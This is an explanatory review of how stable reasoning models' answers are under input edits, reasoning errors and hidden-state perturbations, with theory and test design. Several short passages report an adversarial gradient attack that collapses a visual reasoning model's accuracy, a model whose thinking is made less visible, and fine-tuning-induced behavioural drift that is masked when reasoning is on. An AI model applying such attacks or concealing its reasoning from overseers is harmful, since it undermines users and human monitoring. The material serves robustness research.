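# Stability of decisions in learned reasoning models under errors and adversarial perturbations

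## What a reasoning model is and what makes its decision stable

A learned reasoning model is a neural network that has learned, from training data or rewards, to work through intermediate steps before it answers. These steps let it solve problems that a network answering directly cannot, but they also add places where errors can occur. A different name in the question, a wrong digit in the working or a small shift in the network's internal values may or may not change the final answer. Decision stability is the degree to which the answer stays the same under such changes.

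### Three kinds of reasoner

Most of the evidence concerns language models that write out their reasoning in a text called the chain of thought. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad, because the model writes down the intermediate result from one part of a problem and then uses it as input for the next. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) represents the process as a question x, a sequence of reasoning tokens c and an answer y. The model draws each reasoning token, and then the answer, at random from a distribution that depends on x and everything written so far. Two runs on the same question can therefore produce different reasoning and different answers.

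Latent reasoning models keep their intermediate steps as vectors of numbers. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) attributes the appeal of this approach to bandwidth, since a written token carries about 15 bits and a hidden state of 2,560 numbers carries about 40,960. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes two much-studied designs, COCONUT and CODI. Both feed the hidden vector back in as the next input, where an ordinary language model would pick a word. They repeat this a fixed number of times, then write the answer as text. The usual number is around ten, according to Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, whereas a written chain can run to tens of thousands of tokens.

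Small recurrent models solve puzzles such as Sudokus and mazes without writing text, by applying one network repeatedly to a hidden state. In the general form that *Invariant-Measure Reasoners* (2026) describes, a shared block takes the puzzle and the state s(t) at every step and produces s(t+1). After T steps, a read-out turns the final state into a score for each possible entry in each cell. The best-known example is the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which Jolicoeur-Martineau introduced in *Less is More* (2025). TRM holds a proposed answer and a separate working state. It updates the working state six times, then revises the answer once. Three such cycles make a step, and it takes up to 16 steps. With 5 million parameters and about 1,000 training puzzles, TRM solved 87.4% of the test puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, a set of hard Sudokus, compared with 55.0% for its larger predecessor. *Simpler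 Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) lists one successor that reaches 98.75% by choosing among noisy parallel runs and another that reaches 99.90% by treating solving as denoising.

The three kinds can overlap. In September 2026, *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (Chivers, 2026) still described written English as the way existing frontier models reason. That month, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had improved Astra with a technique that reveals less of the model's thinking. The outlet filed the story under "recurrent depth" and "latent reasoning". If those labels are accurate, Astra is a language model with some of the mechanisms of the other two kinds.

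### Where disturbances enter, and where they come from

A perturbation is a deliberate change to the question given to a model, or to the model's reasoning or hidden state, that leaves the correct answer unchanged. A perturbation family is the set of such changes that a test draws from.

Changes to the question can be very simple. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) replaces the names of characters, or rewrites "$5" as "5 dollars", in 677 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic word problems. Changing the intermediate reasoning requires access to the model's text. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) introduces a fault into a correct chain, such as an arithmetic error or a skipped step, and has the model continue from the damaged version. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) cut each model's own chain at a chosen point,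 usually alter only the last step before the cut, and let the same model resume. In *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) change the hidden state by varying the vector from which a recurrent model starts. The starting vector should not matter, because designers usually set it arbitrarily and the solution is ideally a fixed point, a state that further steps leave unchanged.

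When a reasoning model is in use, disturbances can come from chance, from the model's own mistakes, or from someone who wants the answer to be wrong. These disturbances are not labelled, and the three kinds have quite different effects.

Rounding differences alone can change a model's output. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same models on the same prompts in two 16-bit number formats, always taking the highest-scoring token to remove deliberate randomness. Between 49% and 100% of the outputs differed, depending on the model and the benchmark. Most differences were harmless rewordings, but for one model with 3 billion parameters, the final answer switched between right and wrong on 19% of GSM8K prompts. All the models in the main comparison were small, with 7 billion parameters or fewer.

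The model's own mistakes depend on the difficulty of the problem. Bachmann and colleagues measure them using the "potential", the probability that the model reaches the correct answer if it continues from a given point in its chain, estimated from 128 fresh continuations. The potential drops sharply when the model follows a "tangent", an approach that looks promising but leads nowhere. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, tangents appeared in 18% of the chains of Qwen3-32B and 41% of those of the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. These figures cover only chains that ended correctly, so the models recovered from these mistakes.

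An adversary searches for the change that does the most harm. Chen and colleagues tested LVR, a latent reasoning model that answers questions about images. It scored 72% on clean images from one benchmark and 64% after random changes to the pixels. When they used the model's own gradients to choose the changes, moving no pixel by more than 4/255 of its range, it scored 0.33%. We can therefore infer very little about how a model will perform under attack from a good result under random noise.

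### Stability and robustness

Write A(x) for the model's answer to question x, x′ for the perturbed version, and y for the correct answer, which the perturbation leaves as it was. Then

decision stability = P[A(x′) = A(x)]

robustness = P[A(x′) = y]

where the probabilities run over the questions, the perturbations in the family and the model's own random draws. Stability compares the new answer with the old one and needs no answer key. Robustness compares the new answer with the truth.

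The distinction between stability and robustness is older than reasoning models. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) identifies three definitions of a successful attack on a classifier that researchers were using. They compare the new prediction with the old prediction, with the correct label of the original input, or with the correct label of the altered input. The definitions agree when the original prediction was correct and the alteration does not change the correct label. Otherwise they can give quite different numbers. This affects how to interpret experiments such as that of von Recum and colleagues, which kept only problems that all nine models had already solved. Under that filter, stability and robustness are nearly the same.

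Random sampling complicates measuring stability. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) separates sampling stability, the agreement between repeated runs of one prompt, from perturbation stability, the agreement between versions of a prompt that differ in irrelevant details. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 80% of runs and the same wrong answer in the other 20%. Two runs of the same prompt then agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If its answers also agree 68% of the time across paraphrases, the paraphrasing has had no visible effect.

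### One word problem, four outcomes

Suppose a model is asked how much Maya pays for 3 notebooks at $4 each and one pen at $2. The correct answer is $14, but a model that also multiplies the pen's price by three gets $18. One perturbation of the question changes "Maya" to "Lena" and "$4" to "4 dollars".

| Answer before | Answer after | Outcome | Adds to stability | Adds to robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
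| 14 | 14 | stable and right | yes | yes |
| 18 | 18 | stable and wrong | yes | no |
| 14 | 18 | changed for the worse | no | no |
| 18 | 14 | changed for the better | no | yes |

A model may also go from 18 to a different wrong answer, which adds to neither score. By the table, stability minus robustness equals the share of stable wrong answers minus the share of improvements. The two scores can therefore be equal even when both shares are large.

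Stable wrong answers are common. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions edited in ten ways, nine of which left the correct answer unchanged. Of the 2,014 errors, 60% occurred where the model's answers were highly consistent across versions, and in 77.7% of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer every time. The odds of error were about eight times higher where answers varied, but trusting only the consistent answers would still have kept most of the errors. In *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026), a model asked for the largest planet varied between Jupiter, Neptune and Saturn, while a compressed version of it consistently answered the sun.

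Changes for the better are easier to miss because many tests don't measure them. In *Fragile Reasoning*, a "flip" is a correct answer that becomes incorrect, which is one row of the table. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) measured changes in both directions. They placed 10,000 tokens of meaningless pseudo-words before each question and estimated how much the chance of a correct answer changed for that question. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-5.5's average accuracy rose by 0.6 points, but the average size of the change per question was 4.9 points after a correction for sampling noise. Some questions became harder for the model and others easier, and these changes mostly cancelled out in the average accuracy.

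### Margin

Whether a disturbance changes a model's answer depends on the strength of the disturbance and on the margin, which is how far the model's state or score can move before the answer changes. For a multiple-choice question that the model answers correctly, *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) defines the margin as the score of the correct option minus the score of the highest-scoring incorrect option.

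Suppose a model gives the option "14" a score of 6 and "18" a score of 4, a margin of 2. The answer can flip only if the fall in the first score plus the rise in the second is at least 2. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves for image classifiers that a flip is possible only if the margin is at most √2 times the length of the vector of score changes. Here that length must be at least 2/√2, or about 1.41. The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so the result holds for any model that picks its highest-scoring option. A large disturbance doesn't always cause a flip, however, because one that raises both scores equally leaves the margin unchanged.

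Measurements support this idea. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tests six models on altered French inputs and reports that correct answers turned wrong most often in the quarter of cases with the smallest margins. Du and colleagues compared prompts on which their two number formats disagreed with prompts on which they agreed. At the step where the outputs diverged, the median gap between the top two tokens was about 0.00001, compared with about 5.9 in the matched agreeing cases.

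Margin predicts failure well but incompletely. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* scores predictors by how often they rank a failing case above a surviving one, where guessing gives 0.5. Margin alone scored 0.869. A more elaborate estimate, which projected the effect of an edit from the middle of the network, scored only 0.683. Combining margin with measurements of how far the internal state had moved raised the score to 0.907. A narrow margin also does not determine which way an answer will change. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang found that a model's uncertainty about a question was modestly related to the size of the change and almost unrelated to its direction.

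A written chain of reasoning has a margin at every token, which makes the final margin hard to interpret. A model may favor "14" over "18" by a wide margin at the end even though an early word choice was nearly a tie. If the model had chosen the other word, everything after it could have been different.

### The same answer from different reasoning

The four outcomes leave out what happens between question and answer. *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (2025) reports small edits that break the logic of the written chain but leave the final answer unchanged. In the notebook problem, a model might write that three notebooks cost $10, add $2 for the pen, and still answer 14. This decision is stable and right by the definitions above, even though the written chain no longer supports it.

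A model's answer can therefore stay the same after a step is corrupted either because the model noticed and repaired the error or because it was hardly using the step. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) tested chess-playing language models by corrupting the winning chances they had written down for each move. This changed the final prediction in over 93% of positions for a model whose training had checked its reasoning, and in 41.5% for a model trained without that check. The second model looks more stable because it often wrote nearly the same estimate for every move, or left the estimates out, which left little for the corruption to disturb.

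### When the answer ought to change

If the question is changed so that Maya buys 5 notebooks, the correct answer becomes 22. A model that still answers 14 is perfectly stable but useless. This edit is not a perturbation in the sense used here, because it changes the correct answer, but a test needs such edits to distinguish a model that understands the question from one that ignores it. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses both paraphrases and edits that change the meaning to separate reasoning from recall. A model that reasons should keep its answer in the first case and revise it in the second, whereas one that has memorised the problem may do the opposite.

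Models do sometimes treat a changed problem as if it were the familiar one. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) removes the trick from riddles so that a literal reading gives the answer. Nine models still reasoned as if there were a trick in an average of 49.7% of the altered riddles, compared with 82.7% of the genuine ones, although Gemini 3.1 Pro adapted to the large majority of the altered riddles. *ReverseMath* (2026) reverses mathematics problems so that they ask for a different quantity, and finds that models can drift back to the original answer. One model correctly calculated 100 − 101 = −1, rejected this because a number of feet cannot be negative, and then wrote 100 − |−1| = 20. The correct value of that expression is 99, and 20 was the answer to the original problem.

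## How an error grows or fades as reasoning proceeds

An early error in a model's reasoning passes through every later step before it reaches the answer. Those steps may shrink the error until it no longer matters, or enlarge it until it exceeds the decision's margin. Mathematicians and physicists have studied how errors grow and shrink in repeated processes for more than a century, and much of their theory applies to reasoning models. The theory is harder to apply to language models because they turn their internal numbers into words after every step.

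### The update equation

One step of reasoning can be written as

h(t+1) = F(h(t), x)

where x is the question, h(t) is the model's state after t steps and F is the network. In a small recurrent model such as TRM, h is the hidden state. In a model that writes out its reasoning, h has to include all the text so far, so it gets longer at every step, as Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, points out.

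Now run the same model from two slightly different states, h(t) and h(t) + δ(t). After one step the difference between the runs is

δ(t+1) = F(h(t) + δ(t), x) − F(h(t), x) ≈ J(t) δ(t)

Here the Jacobian J(t) is the matrix of derivatives of F. Each entry gives the change in one number of the new state per unit change in one number of the old state. The approximation holds for any smooth F if δ(t) is small enough. Repeating it for T steps multiplies the starting error by T Jacobians in turn.

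F is a contraction if it always shrinks the distance between two states to at most L times what it was, for some fixed L below 1. Expansion moves nearby states apart. A contraction has exactly one fixed point, and the model converges to it from any starting state. This is Banach's fixed-point theorem, which *Energy-Entropy Regularization* (2026) applies to looped transformers, language models that run one block of layers repeatedly. After T steps, the distance to the fixed point is at most L^T times the original distance, so an error in the starting state has no lasting effect. *Solve the Loop* (2026) derives this bound for the same kind of model.

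Trained networks are rarely guaranteed to contract everywhere, so researchers usually examine the neighbourhood of a fixed point. There, the spectral radius of J, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is the factor by which the most persistent small errors eventually shrink or grow at each step. All small errors die out if it is below 1, and some grow if it is above 1. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested this by training models in which a single setting controlled the spectral radius. At a radius of 1.0, the state never settled, and the model's predictions got worse when it ran for more steps than in training.

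The spectral radius describes how an error behaves in the long run, but the error can grow a great deal before it fades. Suppose the state has two components that each halve at every step, and ten times the second component's previous value is also added to the first. The spectral radius is 0.5, yet an error of 0.01 in the second component produces an error of 0.1 in the first after one step, and 0.075 after three, before it fades. If the margin is 0.05, the model may answer wrongly after three steps but is safe after ten. This matters in practice because *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) finds that the largest one-step stretch and the spectral radius are far apart in a trained model, and that such a model can give useful answers without reaching a fixed point. Different parts of the state can also settle at different times. *Towards Looped Models Done Right,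 Part II* (2026) finds that some later tokens settle before earlier ones in the looped language model Huginn.

If the question enters only through the starting state, contraction erases the influence of both the question and the error, as *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) shows. The usual remedy is to supply the question x again at every step, as the update equation does. The fixed point then depends on the question, but any disturbance in the question also enters again at every step.

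### A worked example

Suppose the state is a single number, the initial error is 0.01, the margin is 0.05, and the reasoning takes 20 steps. Each step multiplies the error by a constant factor a, so the final error is 0.01 × a²⁰.

With a = 0.9, the final error is 0.01 × 0.122, or about 0.001. This is far below the margin, so the decision holds. With a = 1.1, the final error is 0.01 × 6.73, or about 0.067, and the decision flips if the error points towards the other answer. The error passes the margin at step 17, so the model would have kept its answer if it had stopped at step 16.

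Growth factors of 0.9 and 1.1 per step differ by only 0.2, but the final errors differ by a factor of more than 50, so even modest uncertainty about the growth per step makes the final error of a long chain hard to predict. Researchers often report the logarithm of the average growth per step, called the Lyapunov exponent. A positive exponent means that nearby states separate. The exponent is about −0.105 for a factor of 0.9 and +0.095 for a factor of 1.1.

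### Errors in written reasoning

A digit in a written chain is either right or wrong, so it makes more sense to measure how often errors occur than how large they are. If each step has a 2% chance of introducing an error and the model never repairs one, a 50-step chain is free of errors with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) likewise multiplies the success rates of the steps for questions that require several facts in sequence.

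Repair changes the result completely. Suppose that whenever the chain is in error, the next step has a 30% chance of putting it right. If p(t) is the probability of being in error after t steps, then

p(t+1) = 0.02 × (1 − p(t)) + 0.7 × p(t)

The probability of error, p, settles where new errors and repairs balance, at 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.30), or about 6%. Around 64% of 50-step chains contain an error at some step, but only about 6% are in error at the end. The distance from the long-run value shrinks by a factor of 0.68 per step, so repair reduces the probability of error much as contraction reduces an error's size. After a deliberately inserted error, the chain has about an 8% chance of being wrong ten steps later.

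A constant error rate is a simplification. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) gave models puzzles that require tracking an exact arrangement of items through a series of moves. An error at one step made an error at the next more likely, so errors tended to cluster. They also model the error rate as rising with depth. For GPT-4o, their values amount to a 2% base rate that rises by 0.1 percentage points per step. The chance of an error-free chain then falls to about 50% at 22 steps and 10% at 50 steps. A constant 2% rate would leave it at 36% at 50 steps. GPT-4o's measured accuracy on these puzzles was 78% at depth 10 and 34% at depth 30, close to what the formula gives. However, a single error can spoil the answer to these puzzles, and Guo and colleagues expect no such decline for ordinary school word problems, which need few steps.

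The repair rate also depends on the task and the error. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models corrected 24% to 29% of altered chains, depending on where the alteration occurred, though this rate is per chain, not per step.

### Two theories that seem to disagree

Two theoretical papers from 2026 start from versions of the update equation and reach what look like opposite conclusions about long reasoning.

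Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, ask what happens to a change in the prompt after K steps. They assume that each step multiplies the existing difference between two runs by at most γ, and adds at most C times the difference between the two inputs. If the inputs differ by an amount Δ, the final states differ by at most

[A γ^K + C (1 − γ^K) / (1 − γ)] × Δ

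where A is the largest possible ratio between the difference after the first step and Δ. They assume that γ is below 1. The first term then fades, but the second builds up, because every step reads the altered prompt again. With unlimited steps the bound becomes CΔ/(1 − γ), which is not zero. Extra reasoning therefore cannot be relied on to remove the effect of a changed prompt. For example, with γ = 0.9, C = 1 and a margin of 0.05, only changes smaller than 0.005 are certain to be harmless.

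In Wang and colleagues' set-up, the first state comes from the input alone, so A can be no larger than C, and the bound rises with K towards its limit. The formula therefore doesn't support their other conclusion, that more steps reduce the effect of the change. The evidence that longer reasoning helps has to come from their experiments.

In those experiments, four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions from three benchmarks under 11 to 29 different instruction prompts. The experiments measured the spread of each model's answers across prompts, from 0 if all the answers agreed to 1 if all differed. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the spread was 0.475 for Llama2-7b and 0.097 for Qwen3-8b, a newer model that writes longer reasoning. When the prompt asked for a set number of steps from 1 to 16, the spread fell as the number of steps increased, then levelled off, which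 fits the idea of a limited benefit. But comparisons between models don't separate the effect of longer reasoning from that of general ability, and even within a model, easier questions may get different numbers of steps from harder ones.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Reasoning Space*, argue that errors amplify with length. They linearise the update as above and add a random disturbance at every step, to represent the sampling of tokens. They then assume that the growth factor is above 1. The variance of the error grows geometrically, and reaches a tolerated level Ψ after about

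N* ≈ (1 / 2λ) × ln(1 + Ψ (e^(2λ) − 1) / σ²)

steps, where λ is the Lyapunov exponent and σ² is the variance of the disturbance. With a factor of 1.1, disturbances of typical size 0.01 and a tolerance of 0.05, the limit comes at step 10. Halving the disturbances only delays it to step 17.

The paper's main evidence is a sharp fall in accuracy on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. Llama-3-70B did well on chains shorter than about 20 steps, but its success rate on longer ones fell below 10%. The drop came at about 12 steps for Mistral-7B and 22 for Mixtral-8x7B. These figures call for caution because the paper gives the success rate of ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning on Omni-MATH as 12.5% for Llama-3-70B in one table and 76.8% for Llama-3.1-70B in another, a gap that the change of version can't easily explain. The simple model of unrepaired 2% errors also predicts that accuracy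 falls with length, even without amplification.

To compare the two theories, we can put their disturbances into the worked example. The table gives the size of the error after 20 steps. The margin is 0.05, so an error larger than that can flip the decision.

| Disturbance | Factor 0.9 | Factor 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One error of 0.01 at the start | 0.001 | 0.067 |
| A push of 0.01 in the same direction at every step | 0.088 | 0.57 |
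| A random push of typical size 0.01 at every step | 0.023 | 0.15 |

Wang and colleagues analyse the middle row, where the growth factor is below 1, and Li and colleagues analyse the bottom row, where it is above 1. Their theories are compatible, and their conclusions differ largely because they assume different growth factors. With a factor of 0.9, the typical error from the random pushes never exceeds about 0.023, and there is no maximum length of reasoning.

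Neither paper establishes which factor is right. Wang and colleagues report fitted values of γ that are all below 1, but they got them by treating the upper bound as an exact equation. The values also vary widely for a single model, from 0.754 on MATH to 0.015 on GPQA for Qwen3-8b. Li and colleagues justify a factor above 1 by arguing that a model expands on ideas in complex tasks, but elaborating an idea is not the same as enlarging a small error. For their calibration, they marked by hand the step at which each of 100 solutions went wrong, labelled the earlier steps as contracting and the later ones as expanding, and fitted a rule based on how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier text. Under that rule, the model contracts errors whenever its attention is focused, which partly conflicts with a factor above 1. But the labels assume a link between correctness and contraction,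 so the calibration doesn't measure error growth either.

The experiments are also easier to reconcile than the theories suggest. One measures whether answers agree, over at most 16 steps, while the other measures whether answers are correct and shows the collapse beyond about 20 steps. Wang and colleagues note that accuracy can fall as the number of steps rises because harder problems need more steps. Longer reasoning could make a model's answers more consistent but less often correct, which would raise stability while lowering robustness.

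### What the linear approximation leaves out

The linear approximation holds only for small errors. Suppose F(h) = tanh(2h) and the answer depends on whether h ends up positive or negative. There are stable fixed points at about 0.96 and −0.96, and near either of them each step shrinks a small error to about a sixth of its size. If a perturbation lowers the state from 0.96 to 0.06, later steps return it to 0.96 and the answer is unchanged, but if it lowers the state to −0.04, the state settles at −0.96 and further reasoning keeps it at the wrong answer. The spectral radius at the fixed point doesn't measure how far away the boundary between these outcomes is. Lai and colleagues found that this boundary can be extremely intricate in trained recurrent models.

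Choosing a token also breaks the approximation. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) added tiny random changes to the numerical form of a prompt and compared the resulting chains of thought, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model that always picked the highest-scoring token. In about 90% of pairs, the two runs began with identical text, and the difference between their hidden states sometimes shrank, but then one token differed and the runs separated abruptly. A single growth factor describes this pattern badly, because an error too small to change the chosen token has no immediate effect on the text, while one just large enough to change it is greatly magnified. Farid lists the Lyapunov exponent of generated text as still unmeasured, and Jaca and colleagues found that the abrupt separations prevented a reliable estimate. They also compared texts rather than final answers, and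 two different texts can reach the same answer.

A further test in the same study supports the idea that a changed prompt makes texts diverge because the model can still attend to it. When the model could attend only to a moderate number of recent tokens, the altered prompt left the window before the texts had diverged, and they stayed the same. With a large window, the texts diverged later but consistently.

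*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) studies a language model that feeds back a weighted average of the candidate tokens instead of choosing one. This makes the process smooth, so the standard theory applies. When the weights are nearly equal, the process provably contracts. When the top candidate takes nearly all the weight, chaos is impossible as long as the gap between the two leading tokens never gets close to zero. This gap is the margin at each token, so the result suggests that long chains are most vulnerable at near-ties. Real models, however, choose one token at each step, often at random.

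The linear approximation also leaves out self-correction. It predicts that an error twice as large leaves twice the deviation, but when a model checks its work, a larger error may leave a smaller deviation because it is easier to detect. For example, if the working for Maya's notebooks gives a total of $1,400, the model may recheck it because the total is implausible, whereas $18 looks plausible and may go uncorrected. The repair rate in the model of written errors allows for such checking, but treats every error as equally easy to find.

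Checking can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Li and colleagues describe a model that counted the arrangements of the letters in BANANA with no two Ns adjacent. It correctly found 40 and confirmed this by a second method. It then wrote that the second method might not work for identical letters, and finally answered 20.

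## Designing and scoring a stability test

Because theory cannot yet predict whether a particular model will keep its answer, researchers have to test it. A stability test makes a change that should not matter and counts how many final answers change. The count is easy to misread, because models sometimes change their answers when the question stays the same, some edits alter the correct answer by accident, and graders make mistakes. A sound test has eight steps:

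1. State the decision under test and the perturbation family.
2. Choose problems that the model solves reliably.
3. Check that each edit preserves the correct answer.
4. Rerun the unchanged problems as a control.
5. Apply the edits.
6. Sample several answers to each version.
7. Score the answers.
8. Report the uncertainty and any added reasoning length.

### Stating the decision and the family

The decision is the part of the output that the test compares. In the notebook problem it is the amount Maya pays, so "$14" and "14 dollars" are the same decision. Refusals need their own category, because a model that moves from a wrong answer to "I don't know" has changed its decision even though its accuracy is the same. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased questions and sorted the answers to factual questions into correct, incorrect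 and not attempted.

The test conditions include the model version, the sampling settings, the token limit and whether reasoning is switched on. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it harmful, and tested whether its behaviour changed on unrelated questions. With reasoning on, its answers looked normal even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, they shifted steadily as the harmful share rose. A result from one mode may therefore not hold in the other.

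The description of the family should cover the strength of the edits as well as their type. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) sorts most edits into five levels by computing 1 − 2M/T on the finished text, where M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of the two versions. If a generator aims for level 3 but produces a level 2 edit, the edit counts as level 2. This measures how much text changed, not difficulty. The paper's "Stability" score is accuracy with more weight on the larger edits, so it differs from decision stability as defined here.

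### Choosing problems and checking edits

If a model solves a problem only some of the time, its answer may change by chance. The remedy is to run each candidate problem several times, keep those the model solves every time, and collect fresh answers to those problems as the baseline.

A model can also appear robust by guessing. When von Recum and colleagues selected their mathematics problems, the 20 most common answers accounted for 52.78% of the total. They kept at most 20 problems per answer so that a model could not score well by guessing common answers.

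If the test includes only problems the model already solves, it cannot show wrong answers becoming right. It also over-represents easy problems, where margins are probably wide. Measuring changes in both directions requires a random sample of problems as well.

Each edit needs a check that the original answer is still correct. Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write the paraphrases, and discarded those that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. They then had the same model judge whether the two versions asked for the same thing, and used a separate model to check that each version implied the other. Checking only one direction can miss lost information. For example, "Maya buys 3 notebooks and a pen" implies "Maya buys 3 notebooks", but the shorter version omits the pen, which changes the total. Golsefid also requires each edit to keep the original numbers.

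### Running the controls

The basic control is to run the unchanged problem again under the same conditions. If the test edits the reasoning, the matching control is to cut the chain at the same point and let the model resume from the unaltered text. *evalci* (2026) notes that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

A plain rerun is necessary even at temperature zero, where the model always picks its highest-scoring token, because rounding differences between hardware setups remain. Some researchers skip it at this setting, which Faghih and colleagues rely on to attribute changes to the wording. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. In a common 16-bit format, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on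 the 2024 AIME had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the combinations. With 32-bit arithmetic, this variation disappeared. Ideally, the rerun uses the same mix of hardware as the edited runs.

A test of whether one feature of a question affects the answer needs a further control, in which the wording changes but that feature does not. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they instead paraphrased a single sentence, it changed 14.1%. The gender swap may have had an effect, but this comparison gives no reason to think that gender mattered more than any other change of wording.

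A plain rerun would not have revealed this. In another of their experiments, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed more change than repeated sampling did, but 12 of those 14 did not change significantly more than they did under a paraphrase of similar size. The paraphrase has to match the edit in size because larger paraphrases cause more flips. On one question about whether patients could manage at home, the flip rate rose from 6% when paraphrases changed 5% of the tokens to 14% when they changed 60%.

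### Scoring repeated answers to one problem

When a model gives several answers to the same edited problem, the test needs a rule for combining them. Von Recum and colleagues draw eight continuations of each altered chain and apply three criteria. The at-least-once criterion requires one correct answer, the majority criterion five, and the all-correct criterion eight.

If the model is right with probability p on each of eight independent samples, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − (1 − p)⁸ and the chance that all eight are correct is p⁸. The chance that a majority are correct is the sum of the binomial probabilities for five through eight correct answers.

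| Chance of a correct answer per sample | At least once | Majority | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.00007 |
| 70% | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| 99% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

So a model that is right 70% of the time can score 100%, 81% or 6%, depending on the criterion. The at-least-once score shows only that the model can reach the answer, since even a model that is usually wrong nearly always passes. Von Recum and colleagues emphasise the majority criterion because it is less sensitive to unlucky samples, but it is also less sensitive to real damage. If an edit lowers the chance of a correct answer from 99% to 90%, the model makes ten times as many errors, but its majority score barely changes. The fraction of samples that are correct avoids this problem, and researchers can report it beside any of the three criteria.

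### Scoring the whole set

Suppose a test has N problems and records one answer to each before and after the edit. Let L be the number of answers that go from right to wrong, G the number that go from wrong to right, and W the number that go from one wrong answer to a different one. Then

flip rate = (L + G + W) / N

change in accuracy = (G − L) / N

It also helps to report two flip rates, the share of originally right answers that the edit makes wrong and the share of originally wrong answers that it makes right. These rates have different denominators, so we can't compare them directly without the counts.

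The recovery rate is the share of previously solved problems that the model still answers correctly after errors are placed in its reasoning. With repeated samples, the rate also depends on how many samples must be correct, so 95% under a majority criterion is a weaker result than 95% under an all-correct criterion.

When each problem has several edits, average-case accuracy is the share of a problem's edits that the model answers correctly, averaged over problems. Worst-case accuracy is the share of problems that the model answers correctly under every edit. A test can only try some of the edits in a family, so its worst-case score is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy for the whole family. Adding edits can lower this score but never raise it, so the score should be reported with the number of edits.

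Faghih and colleagues report both measures and several others. The table gives their results for Qwen3-32B with reasoning enabled on 275 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original wording | 81.8% |
| Average-case accuracy | 80.3% |
| Accuracy of the majority answer across wordings | 81.8% |
| Correct on at least one wording | 87.6% |
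| Worst-case accuracy | 69.8% |
| Original and majority answers in different categories | 9.5% |
| Chance that two random wordings get different categories | 8% |

They call the difference between the at-least-one score and worst-case accuracy the "reliability gap", which is about 18 points here. They treat the at-least-one score as a measure of the model's knowledge, because a blind guess at a free-form answer is very unlikely to be right. But a model that switches between two plausible answers would also often be right on at least one of several wordings.

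### Separating the edit's effect from noise

Suppose a model answers 200 problems once, again on an unchanged rerun, and a third time after an edit. Compared with the first run, 6 answers (3%) flip on the rerun and 18 (9%) flip after the edit. The edit is therefore associated with 6 percentage points of additional flips. Reporting the 9% alone would overstate the edit's effect by half.

To find out whether chance could explain the difference, we compare the two results problem by problem. Suppose that 4 of the problems changed both times:

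| | Same after edit | Changed after edit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same on rerun | 180 | 14 | 194 |
| Changed on rerun | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 182 | 18 | 200 |

The 184 problems with the same result in both comparisons carry no information about the difference. The other 16 changed in only one comparison, 14 after the edit and 2 on the rerun. If the edit had no effect, each of the 16 would be equally likely to change in either comparison. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2 would then be 2 × (1 + 16 + 120) / 2¹⁶, or about 0.004. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test.

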